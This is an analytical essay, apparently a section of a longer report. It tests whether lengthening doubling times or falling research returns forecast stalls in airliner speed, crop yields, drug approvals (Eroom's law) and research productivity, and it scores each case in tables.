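Boeing's designers assumed that passengers would soon move from the 747 to supersonic aircraft, so they gave the 747 an upper deck to suit later use as a freighter. Boeing was also developing the 2707, a government-funded airliner designed to fly at Mach 2.7. Airlines had ordered 122 of them by 1969, and the programme's manager, William Magruder, spoke of selling 300 to 500. Senator William Proxmire asked why Boeing didn't borrow from banks if the prospects were so good.

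In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding for Boeing's supersonic 2707, and Boeing abandoned the aircraft before completing a prototype. The company went on to build more than 1,500 of its subsonic 747s.

Boeing based its assumption on a judgement about the market, but a fitted curve also supported it. Growth of 4.6% a year from 1959 implied a cruise speed of about 1,190 mph by 1976, which Concorde exceeded. The extrapolation was roughly right for the fastest airliner, but it was wrong for nearly all the flights people took. The IPCC report, written in the late 1990s, instead forecast no significant rise in average speed beyond 500 knots for the next 50 years, for reasons of physics and cost, and it has been right so far.

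### Is the plateau permanent?

Recent work on supersonic flight tests that forecast. On 10 February 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew its small XB-1 jet faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, which bends the shock waves back upwards.

An executive order of June 2025 directed the FAA to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on sonic boom pressure at the surface. The order requires final noise standards by June 2027, and noise at take-off and landing needs another rule.

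The change would allow only a limited increase in speed over land. With Mach cutoff, an aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 760 mph. At cruising altitude, that is about Mach 1.15 in still air. This would be roughly 35% faster than today's airliners, but Harris describes efficiency in this speed range as poor.

NASA is trying to make the boom quieter by changing the aircraft's shape. Its X-59 first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached Mach 1.4 a week later (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). The FAA's proposal would still prohibit these quieter booms if they exceed the limit, and the UN's aviation agency doesn't expect to complete an international standard for them until 2031.

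Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7, slower than Concorde. Kardoudi (2026), in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, reports the first run of the core of Overture's engine, which Boom also intends to use in turbines for data centres. A month earlier, United Airlines' chief executive had said Overture would not arrive in 2029 as planned, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*. If Overture entered service in 2030, it would end the stall at the frontier, but average growth since 1959 would still be only 1% a year.

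### Scores

These scores cover only doubling times. Concorde's development cost is known, but without comparable costs for earlier airliners, we cannot tell whether marginal returns fell before speed stopped rising.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruise speed, 1946–1951 | 15 years | 217 years | 1951 | No | False alarm | – |
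| Airliner cruise speed, from 1959 | 15 years | over 1,000 years | Not before 1959 | Yes, from 1959 | Miss | None |
| Speed record, 1913–1955 | 3 years | 9 to 24 years | 1923 | No | False alarm | – |
| Speed record, from 1965 | 9.2 years | 135 years, then no growth | Not in 1965 | Yes, from 1965 | Miss | None |

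## Did slowing growth tell which crop yields would level off?

Slowing growth did not predict which crop yields (harvests per hectare) would level off. Percentage growth fell both in countries where cereal yields later went flat and in countries where they are still rising. Crop yields are a better test of the signal than chips or aircraft because farmers in dozens of countries grow the same few crops. Yields stalled in only some of those countries, so the rest serve as a comparison group.

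### Thirty-six yield records

Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, analysed rice, wheat and maize yields from 1965 to 2010 in 36 cases, each one crop in one country or region. These cases account for 84% of the world's rice, 56% of its wheat and 71% of its maize. The period begins with the green revolution, when farmers adopted short-stemmed rice and wheat, fertilizer and irrigation on a large scale.

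They fitted six curves to each record: a straight line, an exponential, two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, a line that rises to a plateau, a flat stretch followed by a rising line, and a curve that bends gradually into a plateau. The winning curve needed a small average error, parameters significant at the 1% level, and errors that looked like random noise, with no drift over time. In 22 cases, one curve's average error was at least 5% lower than any other's. In the other 14, they kept the best two curves, unless one failed a statistical check or needed more parameters without fitting better.

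| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Straight line throughout | 10 |
| Rise to an upper plateau | 14 |
| Sudden drop to a smaller yearly gain | 2 |
| Slow start, then a larger yearly gain | 11 |

The counts add up to 37 because a straight line and a plateau fitted Japanese rice about equally well. The exponential curve sometimes tied with another curve for the best fit but was never the best fit on its own.

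The gradually bending curve was never the best fit, though it came close for Dutch wheat and Italian maize. So where yields levelled off, the yearly gain had usually held steady until it ended. If the gain did shrink first, which would have been the natural warning, it shrank too briefly or too slightly to distinguish from the effects of weather.

The two sudden drops were in Indonesian rice, where the yearly gain in yield fell from 110 to 31 kg per hectare, and Chinese maize, where it fell from 115 to 42 kg. Indonesian yields had also risen by then, so their percentage growth probably fell below a quarter of its early rate. That would count as a stall under the scoring rule, even though yields were still rising slowly.

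### The same slowdown with and without a stall

Rice in India is the clearest case of a lengthening doubling time with no stall. Its yield rose by a steady 45 kg per hectare a year. In 1970, when the yield was about 1,500 kg, that meant 2.9% growth and a doubling time of 24 years. By 2010 the yield was about 3,300 kg, so the same 45 kg was only 1.3% growth, and the doubling time had reached 53 years. If that pace continues, percentage growth won't fall below a quarter of its 1970 rate until about 2070. Hindustan Times' *India’s farm yields rise, but China continues to produce twice as much* (2026) reports further gains in Indian rice yields.

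Growth in northwest Europe's wheat yields had slowed in much the same way before it stopped. In *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, Silva, Rijk and colleagues (2026) fitted lines that rise and then level off to wheat yields in four countries since 1961. The growth rates below are calculated from those lines.

| Case | Growth in 1970 | Later growth | Share of 1970 growth lost | What followed |
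|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, India | 2.9% | 1.3% in 2010 | 55% | Further gains |
| Wheat, France | 3.0% | 1.6% in 1998 | 46% | Plateau |
| Wheat, Germany | 2.9% | 1.6% in 2000 | 47% | Plateau |
| Wheat, United Kingdom | 2.6% | 1.5% in 1998 | 42% | Plateau |
| Wheat, Netherlands | 2.5% | 1.5% in 1997 | 40% | Plateau |

By 2010, yield growth had slowed more for Indian rice than it had for any of the four wheat crops just before they plateaued. Ranking the five crops by how much their growth had slowed would therefore have wrongly picked Indian rice as the most likely to stall.

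Across the whole sample, too, slowing growth did not show which yields would level off. Yields grew by more than 1% a year on average in 29 of the 36 cases. Percentage growth was lower in 2010 than in 1990 in all 29, but only 12 had a plateau or a drop to smaller gains.

Falling returns to research were no better a guide to which crop yields would level off. Between 1981 and 2000, China tripled its spending on agricultural research, while its wheat yields kept rising at the same pace and its rice yields almost stopped rising.

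### How soon a plateau becomes visible

If percentages don't help, an observer has to wait until yearly gains have stopped for long enough to confirm a plateau. Grassini and colleagues measured that wait using records of yields that had levelled off. They cut each record off at the year the plateau began, then added the later years back one at a time until the change in trend became statistically significant. This took 4 to 18 years of flat yields. About eight years were enough for irrigated rice in China and California or wheat in northwest Europe, where harvests vary little. In harsher climates, such as the southern Great Plains of the United States, it took 13 to 18 years.

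Crop yields double slowly, so a stall under the scoring rule means ten years of very low growth. Most of those ten years have passed by the time the test confirms a typical plateau. Even this is optimistic, because Grassini and colleagues ran the exercise only on records they already knew ended in a plateau. The exercise doesn't show how often a crop with steady gains would have looked flat for a while.

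Lin and Huybers (2012) addressed that problem in *Reckoning wheat yield trends*. They fitted both a straight line and a rise to a plateau to wheat yields in 50 regions from 1961 to 2010. To judge how much better the plateau had to fit to be credible, they generated 10,000 artificial records per region in which yields rose steadily but good and bad years clustered as they do in reality. Ignoring this clustering makes plateaus look far too certain. For Colombia, the probability of a plateau fitting that well by chance was 0.01% when clustering was ignored and 2.2% when it was included.

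Yields had levelled off in 18 of the 50 regions at 95% confidence and in 27 at 80%. The looser standard detects more real plateaus, but about one in five steadily rising records would meet it by chance. The test also misses many real plateaus. For the United States as a whole, it had only a 22% chance of detecting a real plateau.

In their supplement, Lin and Huybers repeated the analysis with data only up to 2001. Yields in nine countries then appeared to have levelled off at 80% confidence. After nine more harvests, four of the nine (China, Italy, Spain and Turkey) no longer met that standard by the published probabilities, although the text mentions only China. Lin and Huybers warn that people have often wrongly predicted food shortages from short flat spells in yields.

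### The dispute over Dutch wheat

The starting date of a record can matter as much as its length after the breakpoint. *Genetic progress in Dutch crop yields* (Rijk and van Ittersum, 2013) found that Dutch farmers' wheat yields had risen linearly by about 90 kg per hectare a year. In the same year, Grassini and colleagues found a Dutch plateau that began in 1993. They attributed the disagreement to the number of years of growth before the breakpoint. Rijk and van Ittersum's data began in 1979 and included only 15 such years, while their own began in 1965 and included 29. When the період of growth is short, its slope is uncertain, and a single shallower line can fit the data on both sides of the breakpoint.

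Later work favours the plateau. Rijk and van Ittersum both co-wrote the 2026 study by Silva and colleagues, which used national yields since 1961 and found no growth after 1997. But from 1994 to 2016, yields still rose by 52 kg a year in the northeast and 45 kg in the centre, though they did not rise in the southwest. These gains were 35% to 40% of the earlier national rate of 130 kg a year.

Breeding hadn't stalled either. In official trials under near-ideal conditions, new varieties added 74 to 84 kg a year over the same period, so the trials alone gave no sign of a stall. Changes in climate and carbon dioxide added an estimated 26 to 60 kg more, based on a crop model. Silva and colleagues attribute the missing gains to farm management. They estimate its effect by subtracting the other two, so errors in those estimates carry over. Wageningen University & Research's *WUR research identifies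 scope for higher wheat yields in north-west Europe* (2026) points to rotations crowded with more profitable root and tuber crops, which compact the soil and spread disease. Lin and Huybers had suspected European subsidy reforms that stopped rewarding higher output, while Grassini and colleagues had suspected a biological limit.

### Have the plateaus held?

Yields had not returned to their old trend by 2010 in any of the 14 plateaus that Grassini and colleagues identified. This is weaker evidence that plateaus last than it seems, because a flat stretch counted as an upper plateau only if it continued to the end of the data. None of their six curves has a rise, a pause and then a second rise. If yields had paused in the 1980s and then recovered, the method would have put that record in another group, perhaps among the straight lines.

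Newer figures allow a test for five of the 14. Four are the European wheat plateaus in the table above, which held in data to about 2020. Silva and colleagues put them at 8.7 tonnes per hectare in the Netherlands, 7.9 in the United Kingdom, 7.7 in Germany and 7.3 in France.

The Netherlands has since had a very poor wheat harvest. Statistics Netherlands' *Lowest wheat harvest in 25 years* (2025) puts the 2024 harvest at 0.68 million tonnes, after a wet autumn disrupted sowing. Boerenbusiness' *Wheat area recovers from dip, fewer sugar beets* (2025) reports that the wheat area then grew by 16.1% to 112,300 hectares, which implies an area of about 96,700 hectares and a yield of 7.0 tonnes per hectare in 2024. One wet season is weak evidence about the trend, but it certainly doesn't show a recovery.

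The fifth plateau, in Indian wheat, did not last. Lin and Huybers had dated it to 2001, at 2.73 tonnes per hectare, and it was among the most secure in their sample, with only a 0.4% probability of being due to chance. The Tribune's *Wheat output hits all-time high of 120.65 MT in India* (2026) reports that the 2025–26 crop was grown on 33.6 million hectares, which gives a yield of about 3.6 tonnes per hectare. Rajput's *दुनिया के अन्न भंडार में भारत का बढ़ता दबदबा* (2026) reports a final harvest estimate of 122.1 million tonnes, which gives nearly the same yield. Yields are now almost a third above the supposed plateau and have grown by about 1.4% a year since the middle of the flat stretch.

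Scientists at India's wheat research institute credit new varieties that combine high yields with tolerance of difficult weather. The statistical test correctly found that yields had been flat for about ten years, long enough to count as a stall, but it couldn't establish that they would stay flat. The findings for the other nine cases, including rice in China, Japan, South Korea and California, still rest on data to 2010.

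### Slowdowns in American and world yields

In the more recent *A Slowdown in U.S. Crop Yield Growth*, Boussios tested for breakpoints in national yields up to 2023 and found them in 2013 for maize and soybeans and in 2015 for wheat. As of 2019, the maize trend was 1.68 bushels per acre a year since 2013, compared with 2.15 since 1988, and the gap widened over the next four harvests. The new trends for maize and wheat are less than half the growth that the US Department of Agriculture projects.

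That puts American maize close to a stall. Its yield quadrupled from 1950 to 2010, or 2.3% a year, so the limit is just under 0.6% a year. A gain of less than one bushel a year on a yield of about 180 is right at that limit. But Boussios concedes that eleven harvests may be too few to declare the long post-war rise over. Sensors on harvesters differ from weighed loads by 3.4% to 5.2%, or 6 to 9 bushels at current yields. The national yield typically changes by about that much from one year to the next. The maize case is therefore too uncertain to score.

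Whether global yield growth has slowed depends on whether it is measured in percentages or in calories per hectare. In a preliminary study, *Has Agricultural Yield Growth Decelerated?*, Baffes and Etienne (2019) added up the calories from 25 crops that cover about 85% of farmland and divided the total by the area. Percentage growth slowed after 1987, from 2.1% a year to about 1.3%, but the yearly gain in calories per hectare rose by more than a fifth after 2002. The text says that growth accelerated on both measures, but the published estimates contradict this for percentages.

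*Yield growth patterns of food commodities* (Baffes and Etienne, 2024) extended the earlier index to 144 crops and to 2021. A straight line fitted better than an exponential, with yields rising each year by the calories in 33 kg of wheat per hectare. The yearly gain no longer showed an acceleration, and it showed no significant slowdown either. On that line, growth fell from 2.5% in 1961 to 1.0% in 2021, so the doubling time lengthened from 28 years to about 70 even though the yearly gain stayed the same. Maize growth fell from 2.6% to 1.7% a year between the first and last decades of the data, while its yearly gain rose by more than half. European wheat yields did level off during this period, but gains elsewhere made up for it.

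### Scores

The signal is treated here as visible once growth on the fitted line had fallen by a quarter from its 1970 rate, or from its 1961 rate for the world index. Because of bad weather, someone watching at the time would have seen it some years later. The signal appeared long before European wheat yields levelled off, but it also appeared for Indian rice in 1981, and those yields have not stalled.

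| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, France | 23 years | 42 years, then no growth | 1981 | Yes, from 1998 | Hit | 17 years |
| Wheat, Germany | 24 years | 44 years, then no growth | 1981 | Yes, from 2000 | Hit | 19 years |
| Wheat, United Kingdom | 27 years | 46 years, then no growth | 1983 | Yes, from 1998 | Hit | 15 years |
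| Wheat, Netherlands | 28 years | 46 years, then no growth | 1983 | Yes, from 1997 | Hit | 14 years |
| Wheat, India | Not calculated | No growth for about ten years, then about 50 years | Before 2001 | Yes, from 2001, but it ended | Hit | Unknown |
| Rice, India | 24 years | 53 years | 1981 | No | False alarm | – |
| 144 crops, world | 28 years | about 70 years | 1974 | No | False alarm | – |

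## What did sixty years of falling drug output per research dollar foretell?

Marginal returns in drug discovery fell, but no stall followed. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, yet American regulators now approve more new drugs a year than they did during that decline.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell, then a stock-market analyst, and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year, including biologics (medicines made in living cells, such as antibodies). They divided that number by the industry's spending on research and development (R&D), in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. The ratio halved about every nine years. Over sixty years that compounds to a hundredfold fall, the figure Scannell gives in *Eroom's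 Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

"Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards. The tools of drug research improved greatly over the same decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of computing. Yet by 2010 the average new drug cost $2.17 billion in R&D, including failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. A hundredfold fall in drug output per research dollar implies a cost of about $22 million in 1950.

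New drugs per billion research dollars is the marginal return if output is the stock of available medicines and input is total research spending to date.

### Why the number of new drugs didn't fall

Eroom's law describes a decline in new drugs per research dollar, which is easily mistaken for a decline in the number of new drugs. Scannell puts approvals at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. They held steady because spending rose about as fast as drugs per dollar fell. With that ratio halving every nine years, companies had to raise their spending by about 8% a year after inflation.

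Drug companies could afford to spend more on research because their profits grew too. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, but today it is less than its R&D spending. Financial returns on research stayed high and fairly stable from the 1960s until about 2000, while the number of drugs per research dollar fell more than tenfold. Anyone who measured research output by profits would therefore have seen no warning for most of the period.

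### Which causes would lead to a stall?

Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises the four causes of the decline that Scannell and colleagues proposed in 2012. These causes have different implications for future output.

The "better than the Beatles" problem is that new drugs must compete with a growing stock of good older ones. Once a patent expires, generic copies often sell for about 10% of the original price, so a new drug has to be clearly better to justify its cost. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%.

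This could cause a stall, because the stock of good drugs keeps growing, and it may already have done so in some fields. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. But research money then moves to diseases that lack good treatments, so total output stalls only if those diseases run out or prove too hard to treat.

Regulators have also become more cautious, especially since 1962, when Congress tightened drug law after the thalidomide disaster. Stricter rules raise the cost of developing each drug, but they would stop output only if trials cost more than any drug could earn, and governments can loosen the rules.

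Another cause was companies' habit of answering problems with more money and staff, which high profits made possible. This habit doesn't point to a stall, because if much of the extra spending was wasteful, companies could cut it and lose few drugs.

The remaining cause was too much faith in molecular biology and in screening huge numbers of compounds. About 90% of the projects that reach human trials still fail, although most had presumably worked in animals or cells. Scannell and Bosley examined this gap in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), focusing on predictive validity, the correlation between a laboratory model's ranking of possible drugs and the ranking that tests in patients would give. Raising that correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times more compounds.

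Good models also lose commercial value over time, because the drugs found with them become cheap generics. That leaves diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which existing models predict poorly. Companies have little incentive to develop better models, because competitors can pursue the same mechanism as soon as early trials reveal it. Output could stall if nobody develops them, but the cause would be a lack of funding rather than a natural limit.

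A more popular explanation is that researchers have already found the drugs that were easiest to discover. If so, a stall would be likely. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument risks being circular, since the falling efficiency it is meant to explain is often the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find. Scannell adds that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that many biological targets remain unused.

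### The turn around 2010

The long decline ended around 2010. Scannell reports that Ringel and colleagues (2020) found a modest rise in drugs per dollar since then. They credit genetics, which has made it easier to identify patients whose disease has the same cause, often a single faulty gene. Laboratory models of such diseases tend to predict well. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less.

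Approvals rose much more clearly than the ratio. The table uses yearly counts from the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) and, for the current year, its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). The figure for 2007 to 2015 is calculated from the published averages.

| Period | New drugs approved per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2015 | about 29 |
| 2016–2020 | 46 |
| 2021–2025 | 47 |
| 2026, to 11 September | 40 so far |

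Approvals jumped by about 60% and then levelled off. Annual totals vary widely, from 22 in 2016 to 59 in 2018, so the 46 approvals in 2025 do not indicate a decline. If approvals continued at their pace up to 11 September, 2026 would end with about 57. These counts exclude products such as vaccines and gene therapies, which a separate FDA centre handles. With those included, the total for 2025 was 58.

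Drugs per dollar also nearly held steady. Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade* reports that members of PhRMA, the American industry's trade group, spent $51 billion on R&D worldwide in 2013 and $102 billion in 2021. After inflation of about 16%, that is a 72% increase. Approvals rose almost as much, despite the article's claim that they did not rise correspondingly. They went up by 67%, from an average of 29 a year in 2007–2015 to 48 in 2019–2023. Approvals per billion 2021 dollars therefore fell only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47.

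This supports Scannell's more recent view, in his interview with Lubroth, that the ratio has "bumped around flat" since 2010. A rough calculation by the blogger tlint101, in *Talking About Eroom's Law*, found that the ratio rose slightly in data up to 2024. All these estimates may be slightly too favourable because they compare every company's approvals with the spending of PhRMA members alone. They overstate the ratio if a growing share of new drugs comes from companies outside the group.

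The newest spending figures cover a different set of companies. BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape* reports that R&D spending at the 16 largest companies fell from $165 billion in 2024 to $159 billion in 2025. Approvals also fell, from 50 to 46, so the number of approvals per research dollar barely changed.

Other indicators for 2025 were mixed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports 79 new drugs launched worldwide and steady success rates, but also development times as long as at any point in the past decade. The IQVIA Institute, which studies health data, found that thirty of those drugs launched only in China and that an earlier improvement in clinical trial productivity had not lasted.

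### Do the counts mislead?

The number of drugs approved is a poor measure of how much they improve health. On the FDA's list for 2026, a drug for metastatic pancreatic cancer and a tracer that helps doctors interpret brain scans each count as one approval. Scannell concedes that healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it with any precision.

To offset Eroom's law, the average drug of 2010 would have to do about a hundred times as much good as the average drug of 1950. That is hard to believe, because most new drugs offer only marginal clinical gains. A few exceptional drugs could still change that conclusion. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 reached billions of people, and an average over approvals is a poor measure of products like that.

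Financial measures don't count every drug equally, and they changed direction at different times. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* found that the return on R&D investment fell almost every year after 2010, to 1.5% in 2019. The cost of developing a drug rose from $1.19 billion to nearly $2 billion. After inflation, the cost was doubling about every 17 years, roughly half as fast as under Eroom's law.

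Investors' returns therefore kept falling after drugs per dollar had stopped falling. Deloitte's sample may exaggerate the decline because it consists of large companies, which usually enter such samples after a run of success and then tend to drift back towards average results. Scannell told Lubroth that returns for the industry as a whole had probably dropped below the cost of capital, the return investors require for the risk. They may have recovered slightly in the past year or two, mainly because of the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

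Another objection is that the ratio compares each year's approvals with that year's spending, even though the research behind those drugs was paid for long before. The lag hardly affects the long decline. With spending growing at a steady 8% a year, matching each year's approvals to spending ten years earlier would roughly double every ratio but leave the halving time at nine years.

The delay between spending and approval matters more for the recent plateau. If approvals follow spending by eight years, the 50 drugs of 2021 came from the $51 billion spent in 2013, and the $102 billion spent in 2021 will produce the approvals of 2029. To match the earlier return after inflation, the FDA would have to approve about 86 drugs that year. If it approved 47 to 57, approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar would have fallen again, by more than a third. The turn has lasted about fifteen years on the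 usual measure, but the results of the latest rise in spending are not yet known.

Recent counts of new drugs also overstate progress because many of the drugs serve small markets. Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had declined, partly because companies were concentrating on rare diseases. In 2025, 23 of the 46 new drugs had orphan designation, which the FDA gives to treatments for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Some of these conditions are subtypes of common diseases, such as lung cancers with a particular mutation.

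Without the orphan drugs, 23 approvals remain, no more than the industry managed before 2010 with orphan drugs included. Excluding orphan drugs entirely is too harsh, since many treat people who had no other option. But the rise in approvals since 2010 is better evidence that companies found a new kind of drug they could develop successfully than that medicine is advancing 60% faster.

### What forecasters would have got wrong

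Some people were already predicting the end of drug discovery in the early 1980s. Scannell cites a 1980 article in *Nature* about what was slowing drug innovation, and another from 1982 about the possibility of "an end to the search for new drugs". By then, drug output per research dollar had fallen about tenfold.

A forecaster in 1990 who extended Eroom's law would have correctly predicted drugs approved per research dollar for another twenty years. If they had also assumed constant budgets, they would have wrongly expected approvals to drop from about 25 a year to five by 2010. A forecaster who looked at the new laboratory tools instead would probably have expected drugs per dollar to rise, but the figure fell by nearly 80% over those twenty years.

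By 2010, drug output per research dollar had been falling for sixty years, a longer record than almost any other trend in technology, but the decline was about to end. Extended to 2021, the trend implied a cost of $6.3 billion per new drug in 2021 dollars. At that cost, the $102 billion that PhRMA members spent that year would have paid for about 16 new drugs, but the FDA approved 50. Extrapolating the decline in financial returns would have produced a better forecast, since returns were still falling in 2019.

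Soft Machines extended the trend to the deliberately absurd conclusion that in 2329 a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output. Companies would run out of profits to reinvest long before then, but the ratio doesn't show when.

### Scores

Here, the scores use the number of new drugs per year instead of percentage growth in the stock of medicines, because that percentage depends heavily on how many old remedies are counted at the start. A stall means fewer than about six new drugs a year, a quarter of the usual 25, for ten years. Someone who expected the yearly number to grow could call the whole period before 2010 a stall. But approvals were already flat when the record began, so the fall in output per research dollar couldn't have warned of it in advance.

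The fall in drug output per research dollar was visible by 1980 at the latest, and it continued to signal a stall for thirty more years. Antibiotics are the most likely case of the signal correctly predicting a stall, but without a record of spending on antibiotic research, there is no way to tell whether returns fell before output did.

| Series | Return to research | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
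|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US drugs, 1950–2010 | Drugs per dollar halved every 9 years | 1980 at the latest | No | False alarm | – |
| New US drugs, since 2010 | Drugs per dollar roughly flat | No signal | No | Correct all-clear so far | – |
| New US drugs, since 2010 | Financial return fell to 1.5% | 2019 at the latest | No | False alarm so far | – |
| New antibiotics | No dated series | Unknown | Probably, from about 1970 | Not scored | Unknown |

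## Does needing ever more research mean that growth will stop?

Growth does not necessarily stop because it needs ever more research. Drug companies kept approvals steady for decades by raising their research spending about 8% a year, and chipmakers sustained exponential growth in much the same way. Falling returns show how heavily a trend depends on growing research, but they are little help in predicting when the trend will end unless we also know how long research can keep growing.

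### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. It stays constant only if a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage improvement every year.

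The number of effective researchers is total R&D spending divided by the average earnings of college graduates. This is how many people the spending could have hired, though some of the money pays for equipment. Dividing by earnings also gives less weight to less talented researchers, on the assumption that they earn less.

Bloom and colleagues measured the growth rate differently in each field. For chips, they assumed a constant 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, based on Moore's law of doubling every two years. For crops, they used American harvests per acre, and for drugs, the number of new active substances approved each year. For cancer and heart disease, they compared falls in death rates with the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. For listed companies, they used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker.

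The table gives the results from the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The ranges show how much the results vary with the choice of measure.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Maize | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 |
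| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21, or no fall |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | 12 to 116 |
| Listed companies | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 5 to 15 |

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold depending on which firms' research is counted. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold increase, but only because Intel was tiny in 1971. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) replaces college earnings with two other wage measures and finds that research productivity for chips still fell by 5.6% to 5.8% a year, so the result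 does not depend on the choice of wage measure.

Research productivity rose for cotton on the broader measure of cotton research, so it is not falling everywhere. Productivity in developing new drugs fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, which fits the end of Eroom's law around 2010.

Much of the decline in research productivity follows from its definition, which is growth divided by research effort. In the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. If growth had stayed constant, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, so slower growth accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.8. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth, so the yearly fall of about 7% in research productivity only reflects the yearly rise in research effort.

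### Why growth can continue

Economists call the relation between research and new ideas the idea production function. A common form is

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress; if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is positive, existing knowledge helps researchers to make larger improvements. If it is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder.

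Crawford recounts the history of this formula in *Draft for comment*, an essay on economic growth. Paul Romer's 1990 model set φ to 1, so a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth. Romer chose this value partly because it made the mathematics easier. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in R&D had grown about fivefold since 1950 without a comparable rise in economic growth. Jones therefore allowed φ to be less than 1.

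Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate:

g = θ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as the technology improves, which pulls growth down. Growth stays constant only if the numerator rises equally fast. The numerator grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the denominator at (1 − φ) times g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λ × (growth rate of effort) / (1 − φ)

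Any value of φ below 1 is thus compatible with exponential growth, as long as research effort also grows exponentially.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimated 1 − φ for each case. It was 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the American economy and between 3.7 and 7.2 for maize, soybeans and wheat. Chips had the weakest diminishing returns, but their research productivity fell faster than the economy's because demand for better chips drew in so much research. Ranking technologies by how fast their research productivity was falling would have put chips nearer to a stall than the economy as a whole, even though chips were much easier to keep improving.

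### What happens if research effort stops growing?

Suppose that research effort has grown by 7% a year for decades, that λ is 1, and that funders then freeze the budget. After the freeze, only A changes in the formula. Growth t years later is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + 0.07t)

where g₀ is the growth rate before the freeze. The exponent φ has dropped out because a technology with steeply diminishing returns was already growing slowly. The table compares a chip-like technology, with φ = 0.8, with one whose returns diminish about as steeply as the whole economy's, with φ = −2.5.

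| Years after the freeze | Growth, φ = 0.8 | Doubling time | Level | Growth, φ = −2.5 | Doubling time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | 1 | 2.0% | 35 years | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years | 14 | 1.2% | 59 years | 1.16 |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years | 80 | 0.8% | 83 years | 1.28 |
| 30 | 11% | 6.1 years | 286 | 0.6% | 107 years | 1.38 |
| 43 | 9% | 7.9 years | about 1,000 | 0.5% | 139 years | 1.49 |

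Growth falls to half its initial rate after 14 years and to a quarter, the threshold for a stall, after 43, though it never reaches zero. The two technologies lose the same share of their growth on the same dates, but by year 43 one has improved about a thousandfold since the freeze and the other by only 50%.

Lengthening doubling times would give ample warning in this case. The growth rate falls by a quarter within five years of the freeze, about 38 years before the stall begins. On an S-curve that also starts with a doubling time of two years, the same drop comes only about six years before the stall.

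Research productivity would be a much worse guide. It falls by 7% a year before the freeze, whether the freeze is two years away or fifty. After the freeze, effort is constant and growth fades ever more gently, so the decline in productivity slows, reaching 3.5% a year after 14 years, and the signal weakens as the stall approaches.

Bloom and colleagues compare the need for ever more research to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run just to stay in place. They suggest that slower growth in research may have contributed to the recent worldwide slowdown in productivity.

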